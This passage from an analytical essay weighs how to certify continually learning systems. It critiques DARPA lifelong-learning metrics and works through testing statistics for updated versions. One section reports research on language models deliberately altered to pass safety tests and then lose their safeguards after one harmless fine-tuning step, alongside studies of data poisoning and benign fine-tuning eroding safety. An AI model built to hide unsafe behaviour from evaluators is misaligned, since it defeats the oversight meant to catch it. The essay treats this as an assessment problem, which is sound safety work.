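Sample efficiency has a different weakness, because it can reward a learner for leveling off early at a low score. If a learner levels off at 90 after 400 experiences and the expert levels off at 100 after 800, the learner's efficiency is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, which is well above the threshold even though the learner ends up worse than the expert. A learner that barely learns can score even higher. If it levels off at 10 after four experiences, its efficiency is 0.1 × 200, or 20. Such a learner can also score zero on maintenance, since it has nothing to forget.

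This could affect the published averages, because Baker and colleagues included every run, whether or not the system had learned its tasks. They recommend that future evaluators set a minimum score for each environment to establish whether the system learned. APL's software calculates average training and evaluation scores, which would help establish this, but they are not among the five measures.

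The transfer ratios depend heavily on the starting score. A rise from 1 to 11 gives a ratio of 11, while a rise from 50 to 60 gives 1.2. HRL's eight-component system at first recorded average forward transfers of 124 and 383 in two kinds of lifetime. A later table in Pilly's report gives 15 and 27 for the same system and kinds of lifetime, probably because the score processing had changed. APL eventually began shifting the scores away from zero before dividing. It also offered an alternative called the contrast, (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the later score and *b* the earlier one. This gives 0.83 for the rise from 1 to 11 and 0.09 for the rise from 50 to 60. Baker and colleagues still reported ratios for the five systems because they found ratios easier to interpret.

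Some of the thresholds are also easy to pass without any lifelong learning method. In a final test in a simple grid world, HRL ran its system without the lifelong learning components as a control. In condensed lifetimes, the control lost an average of 33.5 points on old tasks, but it scored 2.31 relative to the single-task experts and 16.04 on sample efficiency, far above the threshold of 1 for both. Pilly concludes that nobody should interpret the measures independently, and that maintenance and relative performance are the most useful pair.

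### What the five systems scored

Baker and colleagues list average scores for 18 configurations. The months count from the start of the program's second phase.

| System and test | Maintenance | Forward transfer | Backward transfer | Relative to expert | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPenn, recognition, factored network | −0.44 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.94 | 1.61 |
| UPenn, recognition, meta-learned | −20.81 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.38 | 3.40 |
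| UPenn, search, month 12 | −60.1 | 0.89 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| UPenn, search, month 15 | −14.0 | 1.95 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| UPenn, search, month 18 | 4.4 | 3.11 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Teledyne, complete | 0.56 | 11.69 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.74 |
| Teledyne, without memory consolidation | 1.68 | 10.47 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 2.33 |
| HRL, condensed | −0.24 | 10.02 | 1.19 | 2.49 | 10.02 |
| HRL, dispersed | −2.21 | 10.71 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 6.25 |
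| HRL, dispersed, weight penalty cut to 10% | 0.26 | 9.52 | 1.27 | 2.07 | 3.23 |
| Argonne, L2Explorer | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Argonne, Roundworld | 15 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 5 | 5.8 |
| SRI, condensed, month 12 | −3.70 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 12.22 |
| SRI, condensed, month 15 | −5.68 | 1.42 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 19.37 |
| SRI, condensed, month 18 | −3.05 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.17 | 16.18 |
| SRI, alternating, month 12 | −7.44 | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 4.74 |
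| SRI, alternating, month 15 | −8.82 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 7.11 |
| SRI, alternating, month 18 | −6.13 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 5.89 |

Five measures for each of the 18 configurations make 90 possible comparisons with a threshold. Baker and colleagues write in their text that the systems met the threshold in 52 of these, but the caption of their table of statistical tests gives 45 of 85, and the table itself supports neither figure.

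The stated method was a one-tailed t-test of whether an average was significantly above its threshold, so an average below the threshold should have a p-value above 0.5. Several UPenn averages below the threshold have smaller p-values. For example, UPenn's search system at month 18 averaged 0.88 relative to its experts, below the threshold of 1, but the printed p-value is less than one in a million. These rows appear to report the opposite test, of whether the average was significantly *below* the threshold. The paper's appendix lists the t-values, which are negative for averages below the threshold. If a pass requires both a p-value under 0.05 and a positive t-value, the systems met 49 of the 90 thresholds. Counting every printed p-value under 0.05 as a pass gives 60, and the 11 extra passes are all UPenn results with averages below the threshold.

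The 49 passes are very unevenly spread:

| Measure | Configurations that met the threshold, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | 14 |
| Forward transfer | 13 |
| Relative to expert | 10 |
| Backward transfer | 9 |
| Performance maintenance | 3 |

The figures for maintenance and forward transfer agree with the paper's text. Three results passed on maintenance. Two were from Teledyne, whose system only had to recognize objects, and the third was from Argonne in Roundworld, a simplified version of its usual environment. No system that learned to act met the maintenance threshold in its main simulator. UPenn's search system and HRL's system with the reduced penalty had averages above zero at their best, but their results varied too much between lifetimes for the difference from zero to be significant.

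Argonne ran the same algorithm on the same tasks in both of its environments. The maintenance score was −4 in the richer environment and 15 in the simpler one. A good score in a simplified environment is therefore weak evidence that a system will do well in a more realistic one, let alone in the field.

For an authority that has to approve an individual machine, the spread matters at least as much as the average, because two identical cars could forget very different amounts. HRL's average in condensed lifetimes was −0.24, or almost no forgetting, but the standard deviation was 5.73, so a lifetime one standard deviation below the average lost about six points. (Pilly's report labels 5.73 a standard error, but the t-value that Baker and colleagues give fits a standard deviation.)

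DARPA had also set the teams numerical targets beyond these thresholds. By HRL's month-15 evaluation, they were 6 for maintenance, 3 for forward transfer, 2 for backward transfer, 1.9 for relative performance and 2.4 for sample efficiency. To meet the maintenance target, a system had to improve at old skills by six points while training on something else. At month 18, HRL beat the targets for forward transfer, relative performance and sample efficiency, the last by a factor of about 7.5. Its best average maintenance score in any test was 1.33, far below the target, and it got that score after removing the component that protected important weights.

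### What the teams traded away

HRL's system did somewhat worse in dispersed lifetimes than in condensed ones. Baker and colleagues describe all five measures as numerically lower, although their reported average for forward transfer is higher. The clearest drop was in performance relative to the experts, from 2.49 to 1.85.

HRL suspected that its protection against forgetting was partly to blame. The system protected whatever it had learned at the end of each block, and after a short block it had often learned the task badly. Strong protection then preserved a poor skill and got in the way of improving it. To test this, HRL cut the weight penalty to 10% of its normal strength and ran 15 matched lifetimes:

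- Maintenance rose from −2.73 to 0.26, narrowly missing the usual 5% significance level.
- Relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07.
- Backward transfer rose from 1.15 to 1.27 and forward transfer fell from 9.96 to 9.52, but neither change was significant.
- Sample efficiency fell by more than half, from 7.07 to 3.23.

Pilly had predicted that efficiency would rise too. A setting that improves retention can evidently slow learning, and the team that built the system could not foresee this.

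With the weight protection removed, HRL increased generated replay to five and then ten times the normal level, expecting less forgetting. Average maintenance instead fell from 1.33 to −2.01 and then −3.31. The results varied a lot and the evidence for a real decline is weak, but there was no sign of the expected benefit. Pilly tentatively suggests that generated experience helps a system generalize, while stored experience is better at preserving old skills.

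In the final grid-world test, the effect of task order reversed. Every team faced the same six tasks, with three variants each. HRL ran 100 condensed lifetimes, with a maintenance score of −9.39, and 100 dispersed ones, with a score of −4.32. By then, HRL had changed the system to protect a skill only after the score passed a minimum, and Pilly thinks this is why dispersed training no longer suffered. That is plausible, but the grid-world system also lacked several of the original components and received coded descriptions instead of images, so we can't tell from this comparison whether he is right.

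HRL's system forgot far less there than the unprotected control, which scored −33.51 and −20.97. In dispersed lifetimes, though, the control did better relative to the experts, scoring 2.86 against 2.2 for HRL's system.

Teledyne found a smaller trade-off when it removed the component that consolidates memories. With the component, forward transfer rose from 10.47 to 11.69 and maintenance fell from 1.68 to 0.56. Maintenance stayed above zero in both versions, so a designer could reasonably choose either.

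The meta-learned version of UPenn's recognition system was about twice as sample-efficient as the factored version, but it lost nearly 21 points on old tasks, compared with less than half a point for the factored version. UPenn continued with the factored version because it was more stable.

UPenn's search system changed most between evaluations. The month-12 version used intrinsic motivation, an extra reward that the system learns to give itself, which UPenn expected to help it reuse knowledge. That version lost 60 points on average. UPenn then switched to the factored policies, which reduced the loss to 14 points, and kept tuning the design specifically to improve maintenance. At month 18, maintenance averaged 4.4 with a standard deviation of 11.3. An assessor would want to see the month-18 version tested on tasks UPenn had not used for tuning, because tuning a system for one score usually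 raises that score at least on the tasks used.

Over the same period, UPenn's sample efficiency dropped from 1.88 to 0.83. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence of a new trade-off between learning fast and learning robustly, but the evidence is rather weak because the earlier figure had a standard deviation of 1.96. Across all systems, they found a rank correlation of −0.25 between maintenance and efficiency, which is weak but consistent with a trade-off.

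If maintenance measures stability and forward transfer measures plasticity, as they propose, their evidence for a stability-plasticity trade-off is weaker still. The correlation between the two is 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero, and UPenn's search system improved on both at once. The one-weight example showed that the trade-off is real inside a network. Differences between tasks, simulators and designs may have hidden it here, or forward transfer, which measures a head start on a new task, may be a poor measure of the ability to learn that task.

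SRI's experiment with change detection showed no obvious drawback. Its system normally entered its sleep phase, when it rehearses old skills, on a schedule written by hand. When a detected change in the environment triggered sleep instead, maintenance improved from −5.68 to −0.53 in condensed lifetimes and from −5.40 to −1.93 when two tasks alternated. Baker and colleagues call the improvement significant, but their standard errors are large. In condensed lifetimes the gain is only about one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. In the same table, a plain learner without the replay method scored −3.41 in condensed lifetimes, better than the −5.68 of the replay system without change detection.

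None of the five measures covers how much computing a system uses, although one of the program's conditions for lifelong learning was that a system keep learning with limited resources. APL made a rough estimate for early versions of the systems. They took between 1.27 and 2.53 times as long to process one learning experience as the same algorithm took when learning a single task.

### The measure that failed

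APL had planned a sixth measure, performance recovery, for how quickly a system regains a skill after losing it. After each drop, the evaluators would note how much training the system needed to return to its earlier score, then fit a line to these recovery times over the system's lifetime. If a system needed 300 experiences after the first drop, 200 after the second and 100 after the third, the line would slope downward, and APL would conclude that the system was getting better at adapting.

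The main problem was that some systems never returned to their earlier score. They had no recovery time to plot, so the measure could not be calculated in the case that should worry an assessor most. Noisy scores also made it hard to tell whether a system had recovered or merely had a good run, and fitting a slope to several such judgments compounded the errors. The calculation also needs at least three learning blocks for the same variant, which a condensed lifetime does not contain. In alternating lifetimes, two successive versions of HRL's system had recovery values of −0.31 and 5.29, although their maintenance scores were nearly the same.

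Baker and colleagues recommend simple formulas and particular caution with measures calculated from other noisy measures. They hope to redesign the recovery measure. Counting the drops in performance from which a system did not recover within a set amount of training would at least include the permanent losses.

### No measure of safety

Two of the five measures, relative performance and sample efficiency, use scores recorded while the system is learning. But they reward the total or the peak, so, like the other three, they do not record harm.

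How well a task's score reflects collisions depends on the size of the collision penalty. In HRL's first evaluation, a car earned one point for each meter of progress toward its destination and lost five points for a collision. A collision also ended the drive, so the car lost whatever it might have earned afterward. Even so, a car could collide more often after learning and still keep its maintenance score at zero, as long as it got farther on its other drives. The penalty for driving on the sidewalk depended on how much the car's overlap with the sidewalk had changed since the last step. A car that swerved onto the sidewalk therefore lost points but got them all back when it returned to the road, however long it had stayed there. Pilly explains that this was meant to encourage the car to correct itself. It makes sense as a training signal but would be useless as a safety record.

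Like the other four teams, HRL tested only in simulation, and its driving tests included no pedestrians, so its scores can't be used to judge whether a car that keeps learning would hit one.

Baker and colleagues defend the low number of passes by saying their standard was "perfection", meaning perfect transfer between tasks and perfect memory for the whole lifetime. They accept that this standard can penalize a system too harshly, and they expect few systems to meet every threshold under real conditions. The defense is fair for a research program. A system that loses a quarter of a point out of 100 has forgotten very little, and many fielded machines could tolerate a larger loss.

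But the thresholds were strict only about averages. APL's rule allows a system to lose 15 points on one task if other tasks improve enough to make up for it, although a system with perfect memory would not have that loss. An authority could relax the demand for perfect memory and still be stricter than APL in the respect that matters for approval, by setting a minimum score for each task and counting the lifetimes in which any task fell below it.

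## What earlier test results still show after the system has learned

The Johns Hopkins evaluators scored each system at chosen points in its lifetime, with learning switched off. Once learning resumes, those scores describe an earlier version of the system. An assessor then has to decide how far they still apply, which for failure rates is mostly a matter of calculation.

### What it costs to test every version

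Suppose a warehouse robot goes through 3,000 test encounters with people and handles every one safely. If it failed on average once in 1,000 encounters, the chance of it passing all 3,000 would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5%. Engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a failure, they can claim with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

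The claim holds only under these conditions:

- The test encounters are a random sample of those the robot will meet in use.
- The outcome of one encounter does not influence another.
- The engineers notice every failure, and they chose the number of trials in advance.
- The robot stays the same, both during the test and afterward.

Statisticians can loosen some of these conditions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), for example, offers bounds that allow for doubt about whether tests are independent. But a robot changes as it learns. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if engineers ran them on the same version of the software, and that the necessary testing may be infeasible for vehicles with frequent updates.

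If the robot learns every night for thirty nights, it produces thirty new versions. Even if each one completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the engineers cannot claim with 95% confidence that all thirty fail less than 0.1% of the time. A version that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing this test, and if all thirty failed at that rate, the chance that at least one would pass is about 78%. To keep the total risk of error at 5%, the engineers can allow each version one-thirtieth of that risk. Each version then needs about 6,400 trials without a failure, or about 192,000 in all. For the fleet of fifty robots that produces 1,500 sets of weights in a month, the same method requires about 10,300 such trials per version, or more than 15 million in all.

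To pass, a robot would also have to fail far less often than the limit allows. If its true failure rate were one in 10,000, ten times better than the claim requires, it would still fail about 19 times in 192,000 trials. To have an even chance of no failures, it would need a rate of about one in 277,000. Engineers could design a test that allows a few failures, but it would need even more trials.

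A weaker claim needs fewer trials. If the engineers run 100 clean trials on each of the thirty versions, the 3,000 clean trials together are enough to show that the *average* failure rate across the thirty is below 0.1%. That might satisfy an insurer, but it might not satisfy someone who works beside the robot on a particular day, because any one version could still have a failure rate as high as 3% after 100 clean trials.

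In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan says that current methods of evaluating AI models cost too much to run continually. In one scenario, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that learns about the business and updates every minute, which would produce about 263 million versions a year. Chan also warns that a model repeatedly given the same tests may adapt to them, so later passes would mean less than the first.

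### Carrying old evidence forward

Today's robot is probably similar to yesterday's, but testing each version from scratch makes no use of that similarity. Engineers have faced the same problem with conventional software. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies how an old system's failure history can inform the assessment of a replacement that people believe to be better.

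The value of the old evidence depends heavily on how confident the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates this for self-driving vehicles. Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that a vehicle causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of thumb, this takes about 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor already has some grounds for confidence, the paper's calculation reduces the figure to about 69 million. If version A has driven those miles and the assessor is certain that version B is at least as safe, B needs no road testing. If the assessor is only 99% certain, B must drive about 19 million miles without a death.

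One percentage point of doubt therefore adds 19 million miles to the required testing. To support the more ambitious claim that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers, the conservative calculation requires so much testing of B that an assessor might reasonably ask why A's miles should count at all.

For a system that keeps learning, 99% certainty would be hard to justify. HRL's driving system forgot almost nothing on average, but its results varied so much that it probably lost some skill in roughly half of its lifetimes. Those scores measured driving performance rather than safety, so they do not settle whether the next version is at least as safe, but they give no reason to presume that it is.

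Keeping old results can be more cautious than discarding them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright about software that fails during a demonstration. They showed that, after the fault is fixed, it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the fix changed nothing, than to ignore those results and restart the count, as engineers may be inclined to do.

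Suppose the robot fails on trial 100 and learns from its mistake. If the engineers restart the count, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If they count the failure, the calculation used above requires about 4,740 trials in total, so they need another 4,640 without a failure. When a robot learns from every failure, its owners may be tempted to restart the count each time. Counting the failure assumes that the fix changed nothing, but even that may be too optimistic, because learning from the mistake may have damaged another skill.

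### Proofs, feedback and planted data

A formal proof about a network's behavior usually depends on particular weights. Suppose a robot sets its speed in meters per second by multiplying its distance in meters from the nearest person by a learned weight *w*. It brakes at 2 meters per second squared, so it needs *v*²/4 meters to stop from speed *v*. If *w* is 0.9, an engineer can prove that the robot stops short of any stationary person up to 4 meters away. At 4 meters, for example, it travels at 3.6 meters per second and stops in 3.24 meters.

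If learning raises *w* to 1.1, the robot approaches at 4.4 meters per second from the same distance and needs 4.84 meters to stop. The proof is still correct for the robot as it was before the update, but it doesn't cover the robot as it is now. The engineer could instead have proved that the robot is safe whenever *w* is between 0 and 1, and that proof would still apply after any update that kept *w* in this range. The safe range is easy to find for one weight but much harder to find for a network with millions of interacting weights. Methods that carry a guarantee across an update aim to find it.

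Learning can also invalidate a guarantee by changing the situations a system encounters. The robot might, for example, fail to notice 0.02% of the people it encounters in the main aisle and 0.5% of those in a side aisle with poor sight lines. If one in ten encounters during testing takes place in the side aisle, the overall failure rate is 0.068%, comfortably below the limit. If the robot then learns to use the side aisle as a shortcut and half of its encounters happen there, the rate rises to 0.26%, even though the robot recognizes people as well as before.

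Chan calls it an auto-induced shift when a learner's own behavior changes the data it receives. The shift can reinforce itself because the robot also trains on what it encounters. If it learns to avoid the loading dock, it gets no more practice there and may forget how to behave around forklifts. Its records would contain no failures at the dock because it never goes there, so an assessor who looked only at the failure count would be reassured.

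Attackers can also change the data a system learns from. To corrupt a frozen system through its training, an attacker has to reach the developer's data before the product ships. A system that learns in use gets data from its surroundings, so an attacker may only need access to the places where it works or the messages it reads. A failure-rate bound from random trials doesn't cover such attacks, because it applies to ordinary conditions, and an attacker looks for conditions that a random sample would rarely include.

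A small amount of bad data may be enough to make a system unsafe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues erased the safety features of language models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on a small number of adversarial examples. It also cites work by Betley and colleagues, who found that training on misbehavior in one narrow area could lead a model to misbehave much more widely. An assessor therefore cannot assume that planted training data affects only the skill it appears to be about.

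### A model that passes every test until it learns

Bakman and colleagues proved that black-box testing cannot guarantee anything about how a model will behave after an update on harmless data. In black-box testing, the evaluator chooses inputs and sees outputs but does not look at the weights.

Two networks can give identical outputs in every test and still respond differently to the same training. For example, a very small network might multiply its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. The output equals the input if both weights are 1, and also if *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.1, so no test of outputs can distinguish these two networks. Each is then trained for one step, of size 0.1, on an example in which the input is 1 and the right answer is 2. The size of each weight's change depends on the other weight. In the first network, both weights rise to 1.1 and the output becomes 1.21.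 In the second, *a* rises to 10.01 and *b* to 1.1, and the output jumps to about 11.

Bakman and colleagues define alignment using a list of forbidden pairs, each an input and an unacceptable response. A model is *aligned* if it never produces a forbidden pair, and *robustly aligned* for a given set of training examples if it still produces none after one step of gradient descent on those examples, whatever the step size. They prove that for any list of forbidden pairs and any set of training examples, even harmless ones, a model can be aligned without being robustly aligned. For a network that would stay aligned after the update, there is another with identical outputs that gives a chosen forbidden response after one step, so an evaluator could not tell the two apart beforehand even with unlimited queries.

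The formal proof relies on several assumptions:

- The network's output is a single number, and training minimizes the squared error.
- The update changes only the last two layers, which are linear, and leaves the rest of the network alone.
- The model makes at least some error on the training examples, since otherwise the step would change nothing.
- The training examples and the forbidden input are not related in certain special ways. For instance, the sum of the training inputs, weighted by the model's errors, must not be at right angles to the forbidden input.

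Bakman and colleagues argue that the construction extends to other measures of error. The conditions rule out coincidences more than realistic networks. The restriction to two layers does not weaken the point, because a counterexample in part of a network is still a counterexample. A second theorem shows that a single step can release almost as many forbidden responses as the layer has hidden units, so larger networks can contain more of them undetected.

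The theorem applies only to an evaluator who sees just the model's present behavior, not to one who can inspect the weights or update a copy of the model and test the result. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues therefore conclude that certification must examine the weights, the update rule or the behavior after an update.

To find out whether this could happen in a real language model, they altered two small ones, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, so that each would pass its tests and then misbehave after an update. The update was one training step on 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions unrelated to safety. The results for Llama, in percent, were as follows.

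| Test | Ordinary model, before | Ordinary model, after | Altered model, before | Altered model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, AdvBench | 97.5 | 97.3 | 95.4 | 8.5 |
| Safe responses, Aegis2.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.9 | 54.3 |
| Safe responses, HarmfulQA | 96.6 | 96.5 | 94.7 | 42.7 |
| Correct answers, TriviaQA | 58.8 | 58.2 | 54.9 | 6.2 |
| Leakage score for supposedly forgotten facts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

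The altered Mistral model behaved similarly, and its safe responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 94.8% to 4.4%. Further harmless training did not repair the damage. After 200 steps on the same examples, the altered Llama model still responded safely to only 18.5% of the AdvBench requests.

The effect depended on the training data. Other Alpaca examples triggered it nearly as strongly, and in most of the tests so did Dolly, another set of general instructions. But a step on grade-school mathematics problems left the altered Llama model at 92.3% on AdvBench. An assessor who tried only an update on mathematics problems would have passed a model that failed badly after an update on data closer to everyday use. A trial update is therefore good evidence only if its data resembles what the system will learn from in the field.

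In the experiments, the alteration did not work when the step was ten times smaller, and the altered models already failed many of the tests before any update. Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that their altered language models, unlike the networks in the theorem, do not match the originals on every input, so a thorough enough set of tests might expose them. Their evidence that capacity for concealment grows with size is a roughly linear increase they measured when varying the number of trainable parameters in one model. They did not compare small models with large ones.

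### From a deliberate construction to ordinary models

Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces models like these. Their unaltered models are evidence that it usually doesn't, at least in such an extreme form. One harmless training step barely changed the ordinary Llama model, and the ordinary Mistral model lost at most about seven points on AdvBench. In one odd result from their appendix, a second automated judge's average harm rating for the ordinary Mistral model rose from 1.6 to 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 5 after a step ten times larger on Dolly. However, the model was malfunctioning at that step size, so the rating is hard to interpret.

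A counterexample shows that an inference is invalid, but not how likely the conclusion is to be false in a particular case. How much weight an assessor should give this counterexample depends on where the model came from. A developer who trained the model and kept good records has reason to think that nobody tampered with it, but a company that downloaded the weights from a stranger has no such reason, and black-box tests cannot provide one.

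For models that nobody has sabotaged, the more relevant evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, and much of it is worrying. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a language model's safety training. Bakman and colleagues cite a finding by Xie and colleagues that as few as ten can make a model comply with harmful requests, if it is trained until it fits those examples too closely. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that process speech and other sounds. Training them on harmless recordings raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from single digits to as much as 87%. That maximum came from recordings selected because they were close to harmful material, so it is nearer to a worst case than to what a system would meet by chance.

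Users may not notice such a decline. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that measures quality and safety together, found that harmful behavior often returned while output quality held steady or improved. A company that monitored only customer satisfaction would have concluded that the update had gone well.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), however, found that safety training largely survived when agents were then trained to be more helpful. The findings are compatible because the outcome varies with the data, the amount of training and the model. They imply that old safety results are weak evidence after substantial further training, even on harmless data, but not that every update does serious damage.

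The first few training steps are also an unreliable guide to the eventual damage. In the one-weight example at the start, the early steps did most of the harm. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes the opposite pattern. Early training may avoid the directions in weight space that matter for safety, but the curvature of the new task's error can then steer later updates toward them. When three geometric conditions hold, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time. After a tenth of the training, only one ten-thousandth of the eventual loss of alignment would have appeared, and almost any test would miss it.

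### Certifying how the system learns

If an authority cannot certify every version, it might certify the learning process instead. The certificate would specify the starting weights, the learning algorithm with all its settings, and the conditions under which the system may learn. It would not need to list any of the 1,500 sets of weights in the warehouse. The authority would be claiming that a robot that starts and learns this way rarely becomes dangerous.

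To test this, engineers would run many complete lifetimes and count the bad ones, using the same arithmetic as for single encounters. HRL's main result for condensed driving came from 33 simulated lifetimes. If an assessor had defined a bad lifetime in advance and none of the 33 had met the definition, the true share of bad lifetimes could still be 8.7%, or about four dangerous robots in a fleet of fifty.

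Baker and colleagues suggest a minimum of 11 lifetimes for the program's tests and say that this is probably too few. They chose that number for estimating an average to within one standard deviation. It is far too small for ruling out rare disasters. Even if none occurs in 11 lifetimes, the true rate could still be as high as 24% of lifetimes, at 95% confidence. An assessor would need 299 lifetimes without a disaster to lower that bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

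That is a lot of testing, but the amount does not grow with every new version in the field, as it does when engineers test each version separately. One of HRL's condensed lifetimes, including the evaluation drives, lasted up to about 12.6 hours in simulated time, so three thousand of them would take at most a little over four years of simulated driving. Many computers working in parallel could get through that quickly. Certifying the learning process is therefore a serious option for a system that can learn in a good simulator.

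Baker and colleagues assume a normal distribution when they calculate how many runs to make, an assumption they call strong. Fitting a curve to the results can reduce the number of lifetimes needed, but most of the apparent precision comes from the shape of the curve's tail, which 33 lifetimes are too few to check. With HRL's average of −0.24 and standard deviation of 5.73, a normal curve would imply that about one lifetime in 200 loses more than 15 points. Without the curve, 33 lifetimes free of such a loss would show only that the share is below 8.7%. For results that are far from normal, Baker and colleagues recommend recording only whether each lifetime passed a threshold, which is also safer here.

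An assessor also has to determine whether each simulated lifetime was bad. In HRL's tests, an evaluation block contained 25 drives for each variant of a task. Completing 25 drives without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of about 11%, so a lifetime could show no failures even if some versions in it fail one time in ten. If "bad" means that some version exceeded a failure rate of 0.1%, every lifetime needs thousands of trials, and most of the reduction in testing is lost. The assessor can run fewer trials by counting only the harm that occurs during each lifetime, but then the certificate covers only lifetimes of that length.

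The biggest difficulty is that the simulated lifetimes may not resemble real ones. HRL drew its lifetimes at random from the possible orders of six known task variants, but nobody can do the same for the unexpected events in a warehouse or a city, some of which nobody has listed. Argonne's system forgot old tasks in one simulator and improved at them in a simpler one, which shows how much the choice of simulator can matter. Real lifetimes may also last years, and a process that is stable over six blocks of learning could drift over six hundred. Robots in the same building are exposed to the same unexpected events, so their lifetimes are not independent, and one unusual week could spoil many of them at once.

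An authority that certifies the process therefore still has to assume that the system will learn the same sort of lessons in the future as it did in the simulator, though the authority no longer has to assume that the system stays the same.

### Frozen systems in a changing world

Freezing the weights does not remove the need for assumptions either. In the warehouse example, the failure rate rose from 0.068% to 0.26% because the robot learned to use the side aisle. A frozen robot's failure rate would rise in the same way if the manager moved half of the packing stations there, and the bound from the tests would be wrong even though every weight still matched the certificate.

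*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with this problem for a vehicle whose software and road network stay the same while the seasons change. Safety standards such as UL 4600 and IEC 61508 encourage developers to use operating experience as evidence, but that experience comes from a particular mix of conditions. The paper combines evidence from before the change with weighted evidence from after it, so the assessor doesn't have to start over. Weather records, route details and traffic data can help show that the new season contains fewer dangerous combinations of conditions than the old one.

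This kind of repair is easier for a frozen system. If its failure rate in each aisle is well established, an assessor can recalculate the overall rate for any mix of the two aisles without another test. If the system keeps learning, the rates within each aisle may also have changed, so the assessor needs to know both the new mix and the system's current failure rate in each aisle.

But recalculation works only for tested conditions. When something new appears, a frozen system keeps making the same mistake until its developer issues a replacement. Chan lists adaptation to a changing world among the main reasons for wanting continual learning, along with cumulative learning, specialization and avoiding retraining from scratch. Chan also thinks catastrophic forgetting is less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have more capacity and developers can replay old data or confine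 new learning to a small set of added weights.

Whether learning is safer depends on the size of the gain and the loss. Suppose the warehouse issues a new kind of vest, and the robot fails to notice 2% of the people who wear it. Of the robot's 1,000 encounters a day, 50 are with people in the new vests. If the robot is frozen, it will miss about 30 people over a thirty-day month. If it learns after the first day and its failure rate for the vests drops to 0.1%, it will miss only two or three, about 28 fewer.

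Now suppose that learning about the vests makes the robot slightly worse at recognizing everyone else. If this forgetting raises its failure rate on the other 950 daily encounters by 0.1 percentage points, the robot will miss about 28 more people over the rest of the month, which cancels the benefit of learning about the vests. Any larger increase makes the learning robot more dangerous than the frozen one, even though it has learned to handle the vests. Engineers would need several thousand fresh encounters to detect a 0.1-point increase reliably. At 1,000 encounters a day, that would take about a week, and a robot that learns every night would change several times in that period.

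## Checking an update before it takes effect

A robot that learns overnight can keep running its old weights until the new ones pass a check. Possible checks range from a simple retest to a mathematical proof, and stronger checks generally leave the robot less room to learn.

### Retesting, and how a test set wears out

The simplest check is to run the new version on a held-out set of examples that nobody used in training, and accept it if it scores well enough. This works for a system of any size and doesn't require anyone to understand what the learning changed. If the examples are fresh, the engineers can claim as much for the new version as they did for the original, such as a failure rate below 0.1% after 3,000 trials with no failures.

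Fresh test examples are expensive, so developers reuse old ones. Suppose thirty versions of a detector are each right on 90% of images, and engineers keep the one that scores best on the same 1,000 images. If the versions make mistakes on different images, the winner will typically score about 92%, although it is no better than the others. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a related problem that arises when each new version depends on the results of earlier ones. Those results carry information about the particular test examples, so later versions can come to fit those examples even if nobody trains on them.

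*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the cost. Suppose engineers want to know the accuracy of thirty versions to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence in all thirty figures at once. If they built every version before seeing any result, a single set of

ln(2 × 30 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 35,500

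labeled examples would be enough. If each version depends on the previous result, this formula no longer applies. Drawing a new set at every step is safe but takes about 1.06 million examples in total.

Fewer test examples are needed if developers see less of the results. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) considers developers who learn only a coarse result, such as pass or fail. Each pass-or-fail answer can lead to two different next versions, so thirty answers can lead to at most about a billion versions. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, so the formula gives about 122,000 examples with a billion in place of 30. This approach suits an automatic check on a robot, because the check can withhold the test scores from the learning algorithm and report only whether the update passed.

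The 2015 paper's remedy, the reusable holdout, compares a version's score on the training data with its score on the held-out set. If the two are close, the developer sees only the training score. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), information about the held-out set leaks when a version has overfitted the training data, and the number of such versions the method can handle grows with the square of the held-out set's size.

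Neither method keeps a test set up to date. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) shows that if conditions shift by no more than a known amount between batches of monitoring data, a candidate's risk can rise by no more than that amount. But someone has to specify the limit on the shift, which is hard to do for events nobody expects.

### Accepting an update only with stated confidence

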